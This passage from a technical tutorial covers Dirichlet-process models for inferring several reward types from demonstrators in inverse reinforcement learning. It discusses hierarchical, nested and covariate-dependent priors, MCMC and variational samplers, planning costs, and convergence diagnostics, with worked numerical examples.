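| Speedy Gonzales | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

Choi and Kim count one error for the Dirichlet process, a game by the coin collector that was assigned to the expert's type. They do not count the fifth type as an error, though it holds only a single game by the enemy killer. If each player should have exactly one type, that game is also misassigned, which makes two errors in twelve games.

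The enemy killer's two types are not very different. Both have a reward of 1.00 for killing an enemy, and their rewards for collecting a coin are −1.00 and −0.42. Choi and Kim then had an agent play 20 randomly chosen levels with each learned reward. The main type collected 7.55 coins and killed 2.80 enemies on average, and the single-game type collected 7.85 coins and killed 1.90. The two types collected almost the same number of coins despite their different coin rewards. Their kills differed more, though the reward for killing was identical, which may be due to chance or to the six features that the paper leaves out of its table.

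Counting pairs of games gives a fairer comparison of the methods. Twelve of the 66 possible pairs are two games by the same player, and all three runs put eight of those twelve pairs in the same cluster. The Dirichlet process also put three pairs by different players together, while expectation-maximization did this with 13 pairs in each run, even with 100 restarts. So the Dirichlet process was better here only at keeping different players apart.

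A model that clustered demonstrators could not have found five types among four players. It would have grouped the coin collector's stray game with that player's other two, hiding its resemblance to the expert's. Choi and Kim write that one agent's reward may change with the situation. If so, assigning one player two types need not be an error.

### The hierarchical Dirichlet process

The hierarchical DP is a compromise between the two policies. Teh, Jordan, Beal and Blei published it in 2006 for grouped data whose groups share clusters. Their standard example is a collection of documents, each mixing several topics that also occur in other documents. For rewards, demonstrators replace documents, reward types replace topics, and trajectories replace words. The model generates the data in four steps.

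1. Draw the population's types and their proportions from a DP with concentration α and base distribution G_0. Call the result G.
2. For each demonstrator i, draw a personal distribution G_i from a second DP, with concentration κ and with G as its base distribution.
3. For each trajectory of demonstrator i, draw a reward function from G_i.
4. Draw the trajectory's actions from the Boltzmann likelihood under that reward.

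Because G is discrete, each draw from it in step 2 picks one of the population's types, so everyone's personal distribution is made of the same rewards in different proportions. If the analyst drew each G_i from a DP with a continuous base distribution, such as a normal distribution over rewards, no two people would have exactly the same reward. The personal proportion π_ij has mean ρ_j and variance ρ_j(1 − ρ_j)/(κ + 1), so κ controls how closely each person's proportions match the population's.

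The two simpler models are limiting cases of this one. As κ approaches 0, each demonstrator's distribution over types concentrates on a single type, which gives the model that clusters demonstrators. As κ grows without limit, every demonstrator has the population's proportions and a trajectory's type no longer depends on who gave it, which gives the model that clusters trajectories. An analyst who can't decide between them can put a prior on κ and learn it from the data.

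The corresponding seating rule is the Chinese restaurant franchise. Each demonstrator is a restaurant, each trajectory is a customer, and the types are dishes on a menu shared by all restaurants. A trajectory joins a table with n members in its own restaurant with probability proportional to n, or starts a new table with probability proportional to κ. A new table gets an existing dish with probability proportional to the number of tables already serving it across all restaurants, or a new dish with probability proportional to α.

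Suppose α and κ are both 1, and A, B and C have each supplied one recording. A's and B's recordings have a type that prefers the fast route, and C's has a type that prefers the scenic one. A's next recording joins A's existing table, which has the fast type, with probability 1/2. Otherwise it starts a new table, which gets the fast type with probability 2/4, the scenic type with probability 1/4 and a new type with probability 1/4. The table below compares the total probability of each type with those under the other two models, before accounting for A's behaviour in the new recording.

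| Model | Fast type | Scenic type | New type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering trajectories | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Hierarchical DP | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Clustering demonstrators | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For C's next recording, the hierarchical DP gives 25% to the fast type, 62.5% to the scenic type and 12.5% to a new one. The model that clusters trajectories gives A and C the same probabilities. If the next recording gives no information about the driver's goal, as with the shared road to three destinations, the posterior equals the prior, and the hierarchical DP makes a sensible guess from the person's own history.

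The hierarchical DP needs more evidence to split one person's records between types than the model that clusters trajectories does. For two weekly records from one person, considered on their own with α = κ = 1, the prior probability of a shared type is 3/4 under the hierarchical DP and 1/2 under the model that clusters trajectories. If the records have nine and eight fast choices out of ten, the posterior probabilities are 87% and 69%, respectively. If they have nine and one, like D's, the probabilities are about 1% and 0.3%, so both models split D's records.

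If each person has only one trajectory, κ drops out of the likelihood and the hierarchical DP becomes an ordinary DP. Even with several trajectories per person, a small κ can't be distinguished from a very small one if there are only a few people and none of them changes type. The prior on κ will then largely determine the probability the model gives to a person having more than one reward.

There appears to be no published method that uses a hierarchical DP to give each demonstrator personal proportions over shared reward types. Mone and colleagues (2026) discuss the Bayesian methods for several intentions and name none that does this. Other papers use "hierarchical" in different senses. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a hierarchical prior, but no two demonstrations share a reward. *Learning multiple behaviours using hierarchical clustering of rewards* (Almingol and Montesano, 2015), which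 Mone and colleagues list among the few works that address continuous states and actions, has the closest title. However, hierarchical clustering usually means groups nested inside larger groups, which does not involve personal proportions. *Learning Multiple Behaviors from Unlabeled Demonstrations in a Latent Controller Space* (Almingol, Montesano and Lopes, 2013) does use a Dirichlet process, but it clusters time series of movement, not rewards.

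Work on skills has the most similar structure. Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris (2015), in *Nonparametric bayesian reward segmentation for skill discovery using inverse reinforcement learning*, cut unstructured demonstrations into segments and give each skill its own reward function. In his doctoral thesis, Ranchod (2017) compares such a skill to running, which a basketball player doesn't have to relearn for soccer. Different demonstrations can therefore reuse one reward, as in a hierarchical DP. But the aim is to build a library of skills, and the unit is a piece of a trajectory, as it is for Michini and How, who split demonstrations into subgoals. None of these methods models how the demonstrators differ.

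### Grouping people by their whole mixture

The nested DP, which Rodríguez, Dunson and Gelfand introduced in 2008, groups demonstrators by their entire distribution over rewards. It replaces step 2 of the hierarchical DP. Each demonstrator draws a distribution from a list, and demonstrators who draw the same entry have the same types in the same proportions. The list is a draw from a DP, so the number of groups is not fixed in advance, and each entry is a separate draw from DP(α, G_0). The model therefore clusters demonstrators and, within each group of demonstrators, clusters their trajectories.

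Two commuters might have the same two goals, with one hurrying on four days out of five and the other on one day out of five. Under a hierarchical DP they share both reward functions and differ only in their proportions, so every hurried journey by either commuter helps to estimate the same reward. A nested DP must put them either in one group, which forces them to have the same proportions, or in separate groups, which have no rewards in common because each group's rewards are drawn separately from the continuous base distribution. With separate groups, the model estimates the hurried reward twice, each time from less data.

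Camerlenghi, Dunson and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under a nested DP prior, two people who share even one reward function exactly share the whole distribution over reward functions with probability one. The nested DP therefore suits questions such as which drivers have the same overall habits, provided that the groups have no reward functions in common. Most people who do the same task probably choose from a common set of goals, and for them the hierarchical DP is more plausible. The nested DP also seems to have no published application to inferred reward functions.

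### Using age, region and other covariates

Analysts often have covariates for each demonstrator, which are facts other than behaviour, such as age, region or experience. A covariate-dependent prior makes people with similar covariates more likely to have the same type, or similar proportions of types, before the model uses any behavioural data.

The dependent Dirichlet process, which MacEachern proposed in 1999 and Quintana, Müller and colleagues reviewed in 2022, replaces the single distribution G with a family of distributions, one for each covariate value x:

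G_x = Σ_j ρ_j(x) δ(R_j(x))

Here δ(R) puts all its probability on the reward R. The proportions and the rewards can both vary with x, and at any single value of x the distribution is an ordinary DP. Most applications let only one of the two vary. If only the rewards vary, a type is a rule that connects age to reward, for example a taste for speed that weakens by a fixed amount per decade. If only the proportions vary, the types are the same reward functions at every age, but the fast type might make up 70% of 25-year-olds and 40% of 65-year-olds. An analyst who wants to treat a young and an old driver as the same type will usually want fixed rewards. In both versions, data on 30-year-olds inform the estimates for 31-year-olds and have less influence at more distant ages. Where there are no data, the estimates revert to the prior.

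Blei and Frazier's distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process (2011) builds the dependence into the partition itself. Each demonstrator i links either to another demonstrator k, with probability proportional to f(d_ik), or to themselves, with probability proportional to α. Here d_ik is the distance between i and k, and f is a decay function that the analyst chooses. Demonstrators connected by a chain of links have the same type. If people can link only to those who came before them and f is always 1, this is the ordinary CRP. With other decay functions, the prior is usually not projective, meaning that the prior on how a group is partitioned depends on who else is in the study.

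Suppose A, B and C arrive in that order, with α = 1. If all three live in the same region and f is 1 within a region, the posterior probability that A and B share a type while C has another is 69%, as before. Now suppose B lives in another region, and the analyst sets f to 0.1 between regions. The prior odds of this partition against three separate types fall from 1:1 to 1:10. With the same observed choices, its posterior probability falls to 18%, and that of three separate types rises to 81%.

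If the analyst then reported that taste in routes differs by region, the finding would reflect little more than the 0.1 in the prior, since the choices themselves still favour a shared type for A and B by a factor of 2.3. This risk is greatest when each person has made few informative choices, which is also when a covariate-dependent prior is most attractive.

An analyst who wants to know whether types follow region should leave region out of the prior, fit the model, and then compare the inferred types with the regions. If region has to stay in, because prediction is the goal or data are scarce, the analyst can shuffle the regions among the demonstrators and refit. If the types match the shuffled regions just as well, the match comes from the prior. The analyst can also test whether including region improves predictions of held-out choices. If predictions don't improve, region has only moved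 people between groups and added nothing about their rewards.

No published inverse reinforcement learning method appears to use attributes of the demonstrators, such as age or region, in a prior over reward types, and none of the methods that Mone and colleagues survey does. The closest is *IRL via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018), which models the subgoals behind an expert's behaviour in space and time. It outperformed its baselines even when the expert's true reward was dense, which violated its subgoal assumption. But its covariates describe where and when an action happened, so a prior based on them provides no information about which people resemble each other.

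## Sampling the posterior when every likelihood needs planning

Three travellers can be partitioned in only five ways, so an analyst can compute the posterior probability of each partition. A hundred demonstrators have too many partitions to list, so the analyst has to sample from the posterior instead. Markov chain Monte Carlo does this by simulating a random walk over partitions and rewards that in the long run visits each possibility in proportion to its probability. After discarding the early part of the walk, called the burn-in, the analyst can estimate any posterior quantity from the rest, such as the probability that A and B share a type. The moves use only ratios of probabilities, so, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, the program never needs the normalizing constant, which here would be a sum over every partition.

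### The Gibbs sampler and its integral

The simplest such walk for a mixture is the Gibbs sampler. It takes one demonstrator at a time, forgets that person's type, and draws it again given everyone else's. Let X_i be the recorded behaviour of demonstrator i, and let n_j be the number of other members of type j. The options have these weights, which the program rescales to sum to one:

- existing type j: n_j × P(X_i | R_j)
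- a new type: α × ∫ P(X_i | R) G_0(R) dR

For the travellers, both the integral and the average over the rewards of the existing types have closed forms. Suppose the sampler reconsiders B while A and C have separate types, with α = 1. The weight for joining A is the probability of B's choices given A's, which is 1/23,940 divided by 1/110, or 0.004595. The weight for joining C is 1/3,527,160 divided by 1/110, or 0.000031. The weight for a new type is 1/495, or 0.002020. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, B joins A with probability 0.691, joins C with probability 0.005, and starts a new type with probability 0.304.

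The closed form exists because the logistic prior is conjugate to the likelihood, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. Fast samplers depend on such closed forms. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) presents two for any mixture whose integrated posterior has a closed form, including many common ones such as Gaussian and gamma mixtures. With a planning-based likelihood, the integral generally has no closed form, and evaluating the integrand at each candidate reward function requires solving a separate decision problem. For six reward features, a grid of ten values per feature would require planning a million times.

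Averaging the likelihood over a few rewards drawn from the base distribution is a shortcut that makes the chain converge to the wrong distribution, however long it runs. Neal (2000) explains why in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*. One demonstrator's behaviour often narrows the plausible rewards to a small region, and a few draws from the prior may all miss it. The Gibbs sampler then opens new types too rarely. When it does open a good one, it tends to discard it at the next update, because it doesn't keep the current reward as a candidate and has to draw another as good by chance.

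### The DPM-BIRL sampler, step by step

Choi and Kim's sampler for their Dirichlet process model, DPM-BIRL, avoids the integral. They cluster trajectories, so X_i is one trajectory here. The sampler starts with some assignment of trajectories to types and a reward for each type, then repeats the following sweep.

1. For each trajectory i, draw a candidate type from the CRP, given the types of all the other trajectories.
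2. If the candidate is a new type, draw its reward from the base distribution.
3. Move the trajectory to the candidate type with probability min{1, P(X_i | R_candidate) / P(X_i | R_current)}. Otherwise leave it where it is.
4. For each type with at least one member, propose a new reward R* = R + (τ²/2) ∇log f(R) + τε, where τ is a step size and ε is standard normal noise, drawn separately for each feature.
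5. Accept R* with probability min{1, f(R*) g(R*, R) / [f(R) g(R, R*)]}.

Steps 1 to 3 are a Metropolis–Hastings update, which proposes a change and accepts it with a probability that keeps the posterior as the long-run distribution. That probability generally depends on the prior, the likelihood and the chance of making the proposal. Here the proposal is drawn from the prior, so the prior and proposal terms cancel and only the likelihood ratio remains. This is Neal's Algorithm 5 with a single proposal per trajectory. It evaluates the likelihood of one reward at a time, which avoids the integral.

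Suppose B is the only demonstrator of its type, with a reward difference of 1.10, which gives a 0.75 chance of choosing fast. A's type has a difference of 1.61 and C's has −1.61. The CRP proposes A's type, C's type or a new one with probability 1/3 each. B's choices have probability 0.00646 under A's reward and 0.00626 under B's own, so the sampler always accepts a proposed move to A's type. It accepts a proposed move to C's type about 7 times in 100,000 and a proposed new type about 32% of the time. A single update doesn't reproduce the probabilities 0.691, 0.005 and 0.304 for A's type, C's type and a type of B's own, but the long-run frequencies do as long as A and C have different types.

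Steps 4 and 5 update the rewards with the assignments fixed. The function f(R) is the probability of all the type's trajectories under R, times the prior density of R. The update uses a Langevin proposal, which moves R along the gradient of log f, towards rewards that explain the type's trajectories better, and adds noise to keep exploring. The term g(R, R*) is the density of proposing R* from R, which is normal with mean R + (τ²/2) ∇log f(R) and variance τ² for each feature. The paper prints g with the sign of the gradient term reversed, which looks like a misprint. A program that copied it would compute the wrong acceptance probability.

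If A and B share a type whose reward difference is currently 0, the gradient of log f is 18 − 22 × 0.5 = 7. With τ = 0.5, the proposal is 0.875 + 0.5ε. For ε = 0, the acceptance ratio is 3.6, so the sampler accepts the proposal. This moves the reward difference more than halfway to its most probable value of 1.50.

In a multi-step problem, the gradient requires the derivative of Q*. As long as the optimal policy stays the same, Q* is linear in the feature weights, and its derivative with respect to a weight is the expected discounted sum of that feature under the policy. Computing this derivative requires solving a system of linear equations, but not searching again for the best policy. Q* has a kink where the optimal policy changes, and the accept-or-reject step corrects for any inaccuracy this causes in the proposal.

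Each sweep thus makes a small change to each reward, whereas the expectation-maximization method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues solves a complete inverse reinforcement learning problem for every type in every round. In Choi and Kim's timing test, with ten trajectories per reward function, DPM-BIRL converged much sooner. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* raises a similar objection to the obvious way of combining maximum entropy learning with a Dirichlet process, which would solve a full optimization problem each time the mixture changed, and instead formulates the whole task as one optimization problem.

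### Why new types are hard to open

Step 2 draws a new type's reward from the prior, ignoring the demonstrator's choices. This works well enough for B, who has one reward difference to infer. If B currently shares A's type, B's choices have probability 0.00646 under the shared reward and 0.00202 on average under the prior. The average acceptance probability is therefore at most 0.00202/0.00646 = 0.313.

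If a reward has several features, and the behaviour informs each one separately and as strongly as B's ten choices inform the reward difference, the bound on the acceptance rate becomes 0.313 raised to the number of features. With six features the sampler accepts at most one draw in about 1,070, and with sixteen at most one in 120 million. Real trajectories rarely inform every feature so evenly, but the acceptance rate still falls steeply as the number of features grows.

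Part of this fall is legitimate, because the exact posterior also penalizes a spread-out prior. But the chain also needs a very long time to find a new type that the posterior does favour, and how long depends on how badly the current type fits. If C starts in A's type, almost any reward explains C's nine scenic trips better than A's does, so the sampler accepts 85% of prior draws. Step 4 can then improve a mediocre reward. DPM-BIRL should therefore separate very different people quickly and similar people slowly.

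Neal gives two other ways to create new types without computing the integral. For every demonstrator who currently shares a type, Algorithm 7 proposes a new type with a reward drawn from the prior, and accepts it with probability min{1, [α/(N − 1)] × likelihood ratio}. For a demonstrator who is alone in a type, it proposes joining an existing type, and the factor becomes (N − 1)/α. A further Gibbs step then reassigns demonstrators among existing types only, which needs no integral.

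Algorithm 8 draws m temporary rewards from the prior and adds them to the list of existing types, giving each temporary reward a weight of α/m times its likelihood. It then samples the demonstrator's type from this list in proportion to the weights and discards any reward with no members. If the demonstrator was the only member of their type, their current reward is kept as one of the m, which avoids losing it, the problem that ruins the crude approximation. The chain's stationary distribution is exactly the posterior for any m, even m = 1.

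Neal compared the algorithms on nine numbers, with α = 1 and normal types of standard deviation 0.1. He measured the autocorrelation time of the type count, which is the factor by which correlation between sweeps reduces the effective sample size. It was 8.1 for Algorithm 5 with four proposals per number, 6.9 for Algorithm 7, and 5.2 and 3.7 for Algorithm 8 with m = 1 and m = 2. All of these took between 7.9 and 8.8 microseconds per sweep, so Algorithm 8 with m = 2 performed best. But a normal density takes almost no time to evaluate, unlike a likelihood that needs planning.

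### Counting the planning

Suppose 100 demonstrators have supplied one trajectory each, the chain currently has five types, each with several members, and α = 1. A naive program that replans for every likelihood would solve up to 200 decision problems in steps 1 to 3 of DPM-BIRL, and ten more in steps 4 and 5.

Most of that work is repetition. Q* depends on a type's reward and not on its members, so the program can store Q* for each type, along with the log-likelihood of every trajectory under every type, until that type's reward changes. Moving a trajectory between existing types then takes two table lookups. Updating α needs no planning, and neither does updating η as long as the likelihood uses Q* for optimal behaviour, as it does here. The program needs to plan only for rewards drawn for new types and rewards proposed in step 4.

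| Sampler | Plans for new types | Plans for reward updates | Total per sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 5, one proposal each (DPM-BIRL) | 1 on average | 5 | 6 |
| Algorithm 5, four proposals each | 4 on average | 5 | 9 |
| Algorithm 7 | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Algorithm 8, m = 1 | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Algorithm 8, m = 2 | 200 | 5 | 205 |

Algorithm 5 needs little planning because the CRP proposes a new type for only one trajectory in a hundred. Algorithm 7 proposes one for every trajectory but multiplies the acceptance ratio by 1/99. When the fresh reward fits worse than the current one, as it usually does, the two algorithms open new types at almost the same rate per sweep, but Algorithm 7 computes about a hundred times as many plans. It opens new types faster only when the fresh reward fits better.

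Algorithm 7's extra Gibbs step is more attractive because it chooses among existing types, so an analyst can add it to DPM-BIRL with only lookups and no extra planning. Algorithm 5 on its own tends to propose the large types and may take many sweeps to move a trajectory into a small type where it belongs.

Running time depends on more than the number of plans. Bighashdel and colleagues compared two versions of expectation-maximization that use the CRP to fit neural network rewards. One solves for a new policy at every trajectory and weighs all the types at once. The other draws a candidate type from the CRP, accepts it by likelihood ratio, and plans only if the candidate is new. The second was faster per iteration, but the first converged sooner overall. Their network shares most of its layers across types, so a new type starts with useful features, unlike a reward drawn from a broad prior.

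Parallel hardware can also change the comparison. Algorithm 8 draws its temporary rewards from the prior regardless of the chain's state, so a program can draw all 100 before the sweep and plan for them together. It can't reduce planning further by reusing one fixed library of solved rewards for the whole run, because that would replace the base distribution with a finite list and restrict the step 4 updates to that list.

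### Moving whole groups at once

All the algorithms so far move one demonstrator at a time. To divide a large type in two, the chain has to pass through states where only one or two people have left, and those states may be improbable. Jain and Neal (2007), in *Splitting and Merging Components of a Nonconjugate Dirichlet Process Mixture Model*, propose moving the whole departing group in one step.

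The split-merge sampler picks two demonstrators at random. If they share a type, it proposes to split that type; otherwise, it proposes to merge their two types. To prepare a split, it puts one of the pair in each half, divides the other members at random and draws a reward for each half from the prior. It then runs a few Gibbs scans within these halves, alternately updating memberships and rewards. One last scan from the resulting launch state produces the proposal. For a merge, it prepares the combined type's reward with a few scans in the same way. It accepts or rejects the whole change at once, using the ratio of posterior probabilities and the ratio of the probabilities of proposing the change and its reverse.

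The preparatory scans matter because a random division almost never looks like two coherent types. Jain and Neal simulated 100 points from five groups in two dimensions and started each sampler with all the points together. With five preparatory scans and one ordinary Gibbs pass per iteration, split-merge needed about four iterations of burn-in, but without the preparatory scans it needed about 500. Algorithm 8 with three temporary components needed 1,000. Algorithm 5 needed 3,200, but its iterations were about 5.5 times faster, so it finished burn-in before Algorithm 8.

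Jain and Neal's split-merge sampler requires conditional conjugacy, which means that each parameter must have a tractable distribution when the others are fixed. Planning-based likelihoods lack this property, so the sampler can't be applied directly to reward types. But only the last scan needs conditional conjugacy, because the acceptance ratio includes that scan's exact probability density, and Jain and Neal note that other kinds of update could replace the preparatory scans. Langevin steps could therefore prepare the rewards, and a final Gaussian step from the launch state would have a computable density. The membership updates need only likelihoods under two known rewards, so they cause no difficulty.

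With five preparatory scans for each side and one plan per reward update, a split or merge takes about 20 plans, regardless of the number of demonstrators. For the hundred demonstrators above, DPM-BIRL with one such move per sweep would need about 26 plans, a quarter as many as Algorithm 8 with m = 1. Five scans may not be enough, though, because they start from rewards drawn from the prior, which in many dimensions are far from anything plausible. Jain and Neal also warn that a split may fail in very high dimensions because the reverse merge is unlikely to reproduce the original parameters, though they did not encounter such a case. Their results are for normal mixtures, so they don't show whether the adapted move works well for rewards.

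### Warm starts and approximate planning

Each plan can also be computed faster by reusing earlier values. Value iteration computes Q* by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to a guess, and each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A Langevin step changes the reward only a little, so the values for the previous reward are a good first guess. The sampler in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) starts value iteration from the values of the last accepted reward.

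A warm start does no harm if the program iterates until the error is negligible, because every starting guess leads to the same Q*. If the program stops after a few backups, the computed likelihood depends partly on the chain's recent states. The same reward can then have different likelihoods on two visits, so the acceptance rule no longer balances moves in the two directions, and it becomes hard to say what distribution the chain samples from.

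Stopping early is safer when every call starts from the same guess. The approximate Q* then depends only on the reward, so the chain samples exactly from the posterior of a slightly different model. If the guess is zero everywhere, that model describes demonstrators who plan a fixed number of steps ahead. Katupilla and Lakshminath use 100 backups per call in a soft version of value iteration, which replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth average that favours the better ones. After 100 backups, at most 0.003% of the initial error remains with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 0.6% with γ = 0.95, but as much as 37% can remain with γ = 0.99.

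Small errors in Q* add up in the log-likelihood over a trajectory. If every entry is within e of the truth, the log-probability of each action is off by at most 2ηe. Over 40 steps with η = 1 and e = 0.01, the worst-case error in the log-likelihood is 0.8, or a factor of 2.2 in the likelihood. That is about as large as all the evidence that A and B share a type. The errors rarely all have the same sign, but an analyst who plans approximately should repeat part of the run with a tighter tolerance and compare the type counts.

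Approximate plans can also screen proposals without changing the target distribution. The sampler first accepts or rejects a proposal using the approximate likelihood ratio. If the proposal passes, the sampler plans exactly and accepts with probability min{1, exact ratio / approximate ratio}. Most draws for new types would fail the first test and never need exact planning. The approximation must still depend on the reward alone.

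*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also avoids planning, by sampling Q-values instead of rewards. Given Q*, the Bellman equation yields the reward in a single step. But there is one Q-value for each state and action, so the chain may have to explore many more dimensions than there are reward features.

### Results on a gridworld and a simulated highway

Choi and Kim tested DPM-BIRL on two simulated problems with known rewards. The first was an 8 × 8 grid with four moves, each of which went in a random direction 20% of the time. The reward had 16 features, one for each 2 × 2 block of cells. For each of ten random instances, they generated three reward functions, in which each block had a 20% chance of a nonzero reward between −1 and 1, and recorded 40-step trajectories. They measured the value loss, which is how much less true reward an agent earns by following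 the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true reward.

The paper gives the gridworld results only as plots. Once each agent had supplied more than a few trajectories, DPM-BIRL had a lower value loss and matched the true groups better than expectation-maximization capped at three, six or nine types. Bighashdel and colleagues later ran DPM-BIRL on the same kind of grid, with six random environments, and report that their own methods had a significantly lower value loss. The true rewards there were linear in the features, as DPM-BIRL assumes, so a wrong form of reward function cannot explain the gap.

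The highway problem had three lanes, two speeds for the learner's car and slower traffic ahead. Six features recorded collisions, the lane and the speed. One simulated driver liked the left lane at high speed, another liked the right lane at high speed, and both avoided collisions. The third liked to drive at the lower speed and hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories of 40 steps, and Choi and Kim repeated the experiment on ten data sets. An F-score of 1 means the groups match the drivers perfectly, and the ± values are standard errors.

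| Method | Value loss | F-score | Types found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit to each trajectory | 0.52 ± 0.05 | | |
| Expectation-maximization, J = 3 | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 0.80 | 2.20 ± 0.20 |
| Expectation-maximization, J = 6 | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 0.96 | 3.10 ± 0.18 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform base distribution | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.98 | 3.30 ± 0.15 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal base distribution | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.99 | 3.10 ± 0.10 |

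If each run reported a whole number of types, we can work out from the averages and standard errors how often each number occurred across the ten data sets. DPM-BIRL with the normal base distribution found three types in nine data sets and four types in one. With the uniform base distribution, it found three types in seven data sets and four types in three. Expectation-maximization with J = 6 found three types in seven data sets, four types in two and two types in one.

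DPM-BIRL's value loss of 0.36 is well below 0.89, but the difference is less than the standard error of the higher figure, 0.57. A few very bad runs, stuck in local optima, probably account for most of the 0.89 average. The improvement over separate fits, from 0.52 to about 0.35, is smaller but much more consistent.

Nine trajectories from three very different drivers are also an easy test of the sampler, because nearly any reward drawn from the prior would fit better than a shared one. The experiment shows little about how long DPM-BIRL takes with a hundred demonstrators, or with pairs as similar as A and B.

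### Detecting a chain that has not converged

A chain's trace, a plot of a quantity against the iteration number, can be flat even when the chain is stuck on a wrong grouping. Jain and Neal grouped 74 beetles of three species by six body measurements, without using the species. With vague priors and all the beetles starting in one group, Algorithm 8 left them there for all 5,000 iterations, so its trace was perfectly flat. Split-merge found three groups in the right proportions within twenty iterations.

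Jain and Neal then started Algorithm 8 from the three-group state that split-merge had found, and it stayed there. The three-group state therefore had high posterior probability, and the difference between the samplers was not caused by a bug in split-merge. Algorithm 8 reached equilibrium sooner when they started it with every beetle in its own group than when they started it with a single group.

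An analyst can apply the same checks by running several chains from overdispersed starts, meaning starts more extreme than the posterior is likely to be. One chain should begin with all demonstrators in a single type and another with each demonstrator in a separate type. Others can begin from partitions drawn from the prior. Starting with separate types takes more computation when the likelihood needs planning, since with 100 demonstrators the first sweep updates 100 rewards instead of five, but the computation falls as types merge. If the chain that started with a single type has two types and the chain that started with separate types has six, at least one of them hasn't converged. Katupilla and Lakshminath's runs, which still had surplus types after 300 passes, might have looked finished to someone who watched only one of them for a short time.

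The trace of the type count K is the natural first check, but two chains can have the same K and still group the demonstrators differently. Jain and Neal therefore also tracked the shares of observations in the largest groups, and whether two particular observations shared a group. For reward types, the pairs worth tracking are those the analyst cares about or whose grouping is in doubt, such as A and B. The reward of "type 1" is a poor choice because the numbering of types can change during a run.

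The log posterior, up to its constant, shows whether one chain is stuck somewhere much less probable than another. When K changes, it is harder to interpret, because each extra type adds the log prior density of another reward function, which depends on the units of the reward. A jump in the log posterior when a type appears may therefore mean little. Plotting the log-likelihood alongside it, or comparing only iterations with the same K, avoids this problem.

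R-hat, a standard summary of traces, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 when the chains agree. It can't detect a failure that all the chains share, so its usefulness depends on how varied their starting points are. It also fails for a quantity that never changes within any chain, which is often true of K when the types are distinct.

The travellers example can also be used to test the program. Its one-step problem has an exact answer, so a correct sampler with α = 1 must spend 69.0% of its sweeps with A and B together and C apart, and 30.3% with all three apart. If the autocorrelation time is about 10, then 10,000 sweeps give about as much information as 1,000 independent draws, and the sampler's estimate of the first figure should be within about three percentage points of the exact value. This test may well reveal a reversed sign in the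 Langevin step, or a new-type proposal with the wrong weight, in seconds. In a problem with real planning, the same mistake could look like an unexpected finding about the demonstrators.

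## Faster approximate fitting by variational inference and expectation-maximization

Ten thousand sweeps with 26 plans each require solving 260,000 decision problems, which is too many if each takes seconds. Variational inference and expectation-maximization replace the random walk with an optimization that usually needs far fewer steps, but the answer is approximate and often understates the uncertainty.

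### Variational inference with a truncated stick

Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. Blei and Jordan (2006), in *Variational Inference for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, applied it to these models because sampling can be prohibitively slow. Their approximation q keeps only the first L pieces of the stick and treats the stick fractions B_j, the rewards R_j and each demonstrator's type as independent:

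q = Π_j q(B_j) × Π_j q(R_j) × Π_i q(type of i)

In the true posterior they are not independent. If B joins A's type, for example, that type's reward shifts.

Let z_ij be the probability under q that demonstrator i has type j. The program maximizes

F = Σ_i Σ_j z_ij E[log P(X_i | R_j)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

Here E is an average under q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. F never exceeds the log-probability of the data. The gap between the two is the divergence of q from the posterior, so raising F brings q closer to the posterior. The program updates one factor at a time and repeats until nothing changes:

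1. **Assignments.** Set z_ij proportional to exp(E[log ρ_j] + E[log P(X_i | R_j)]), where E[log ρ_j] = E[log B_j] + Σ_{k<j} E[log(1 − B_k)].
2. **Stick fractions.** Set q(B_j) to a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + Σ_i z_ij and α + Σ_i Σ_{k>j} z_ik, which count the expected members of type j and of all later types. The last fraction is fixed at 1.
3. **Rewards.** Set q(R_j) proportional to G_0(R_j) × Π_i P(X_i | R_j)^z_ij, so that each demonstrator counts in proportion to their probability of having the type.

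For the travellers, all three updates have closed forms. With α = 1, they converge to A and B in one type with probability above 99% and C in another, whether A and B start together or apart. The exact probability that A and B share a type is 69%. The approximation treats their types as independent, so it cannot represent "A and B share a type, or each has their own", and it puts nearly all its probability on the more probable grouping. F is then −18.0, compared with an exact log-probability of −16.2.

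### Truncation error and larger errors

Cutting the stick off after L types is the least of the errors. Ishwaran and James showed in 2001 that truncating the prior changes the probabilities of all possible data sets by a total of at most about

4N × exp(−(L − 1)/α)

The largest possible total is 2. For 100 demonstrators and α = 1, the bound is 0.05 at L = 10 and 0.000002 at L = 20. Keeping it below 0.01 takes 12 types when α = 1 and 54 when α = 5. With 10,000 demonstrators, those numbers rise only to 17 and 78 types. Blei and Jordan truncate the approximation but leave the model infinite, so for their method the bound is only a guide to choosing L.

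The travellers example has already shown one larger error, the understated uncertainty about A and B. Another is that the program can switch a type off too early and then be unable to bring it back. When a type is empty, q(R_j) is the prior, and the assignment update scores the type by the log-likelihood averaged over the prior. An exact calculation would use the logarithm of the average likelihood, which is always at least as large. For B's choices the two values are −10 and −6.2, so the approximation undervalues an empty type by a factor of more than 40.

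A wide prior makes this much worse. With the uniform prior from −50 to 50, the average log-likelihood for ten choices is −125. If the program starts with all three travellers in one type, C's probability of moving to an empty type is below 10^−50, so C never leaves, even though the exact posterior odds are 119 to 1 in favour of giving C a separate type from A and B. With the logistic prior, C's probability of moving to an empty type starts at about 3% and grows over the next few passes until C separates.

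The program can also stop at other local optima, such as one where two inferred types each mix two real ones. Starting it many times with several occupied types and random rewards helps with both problems, and the results can be compared by their values of F.

### Replacing the reward update

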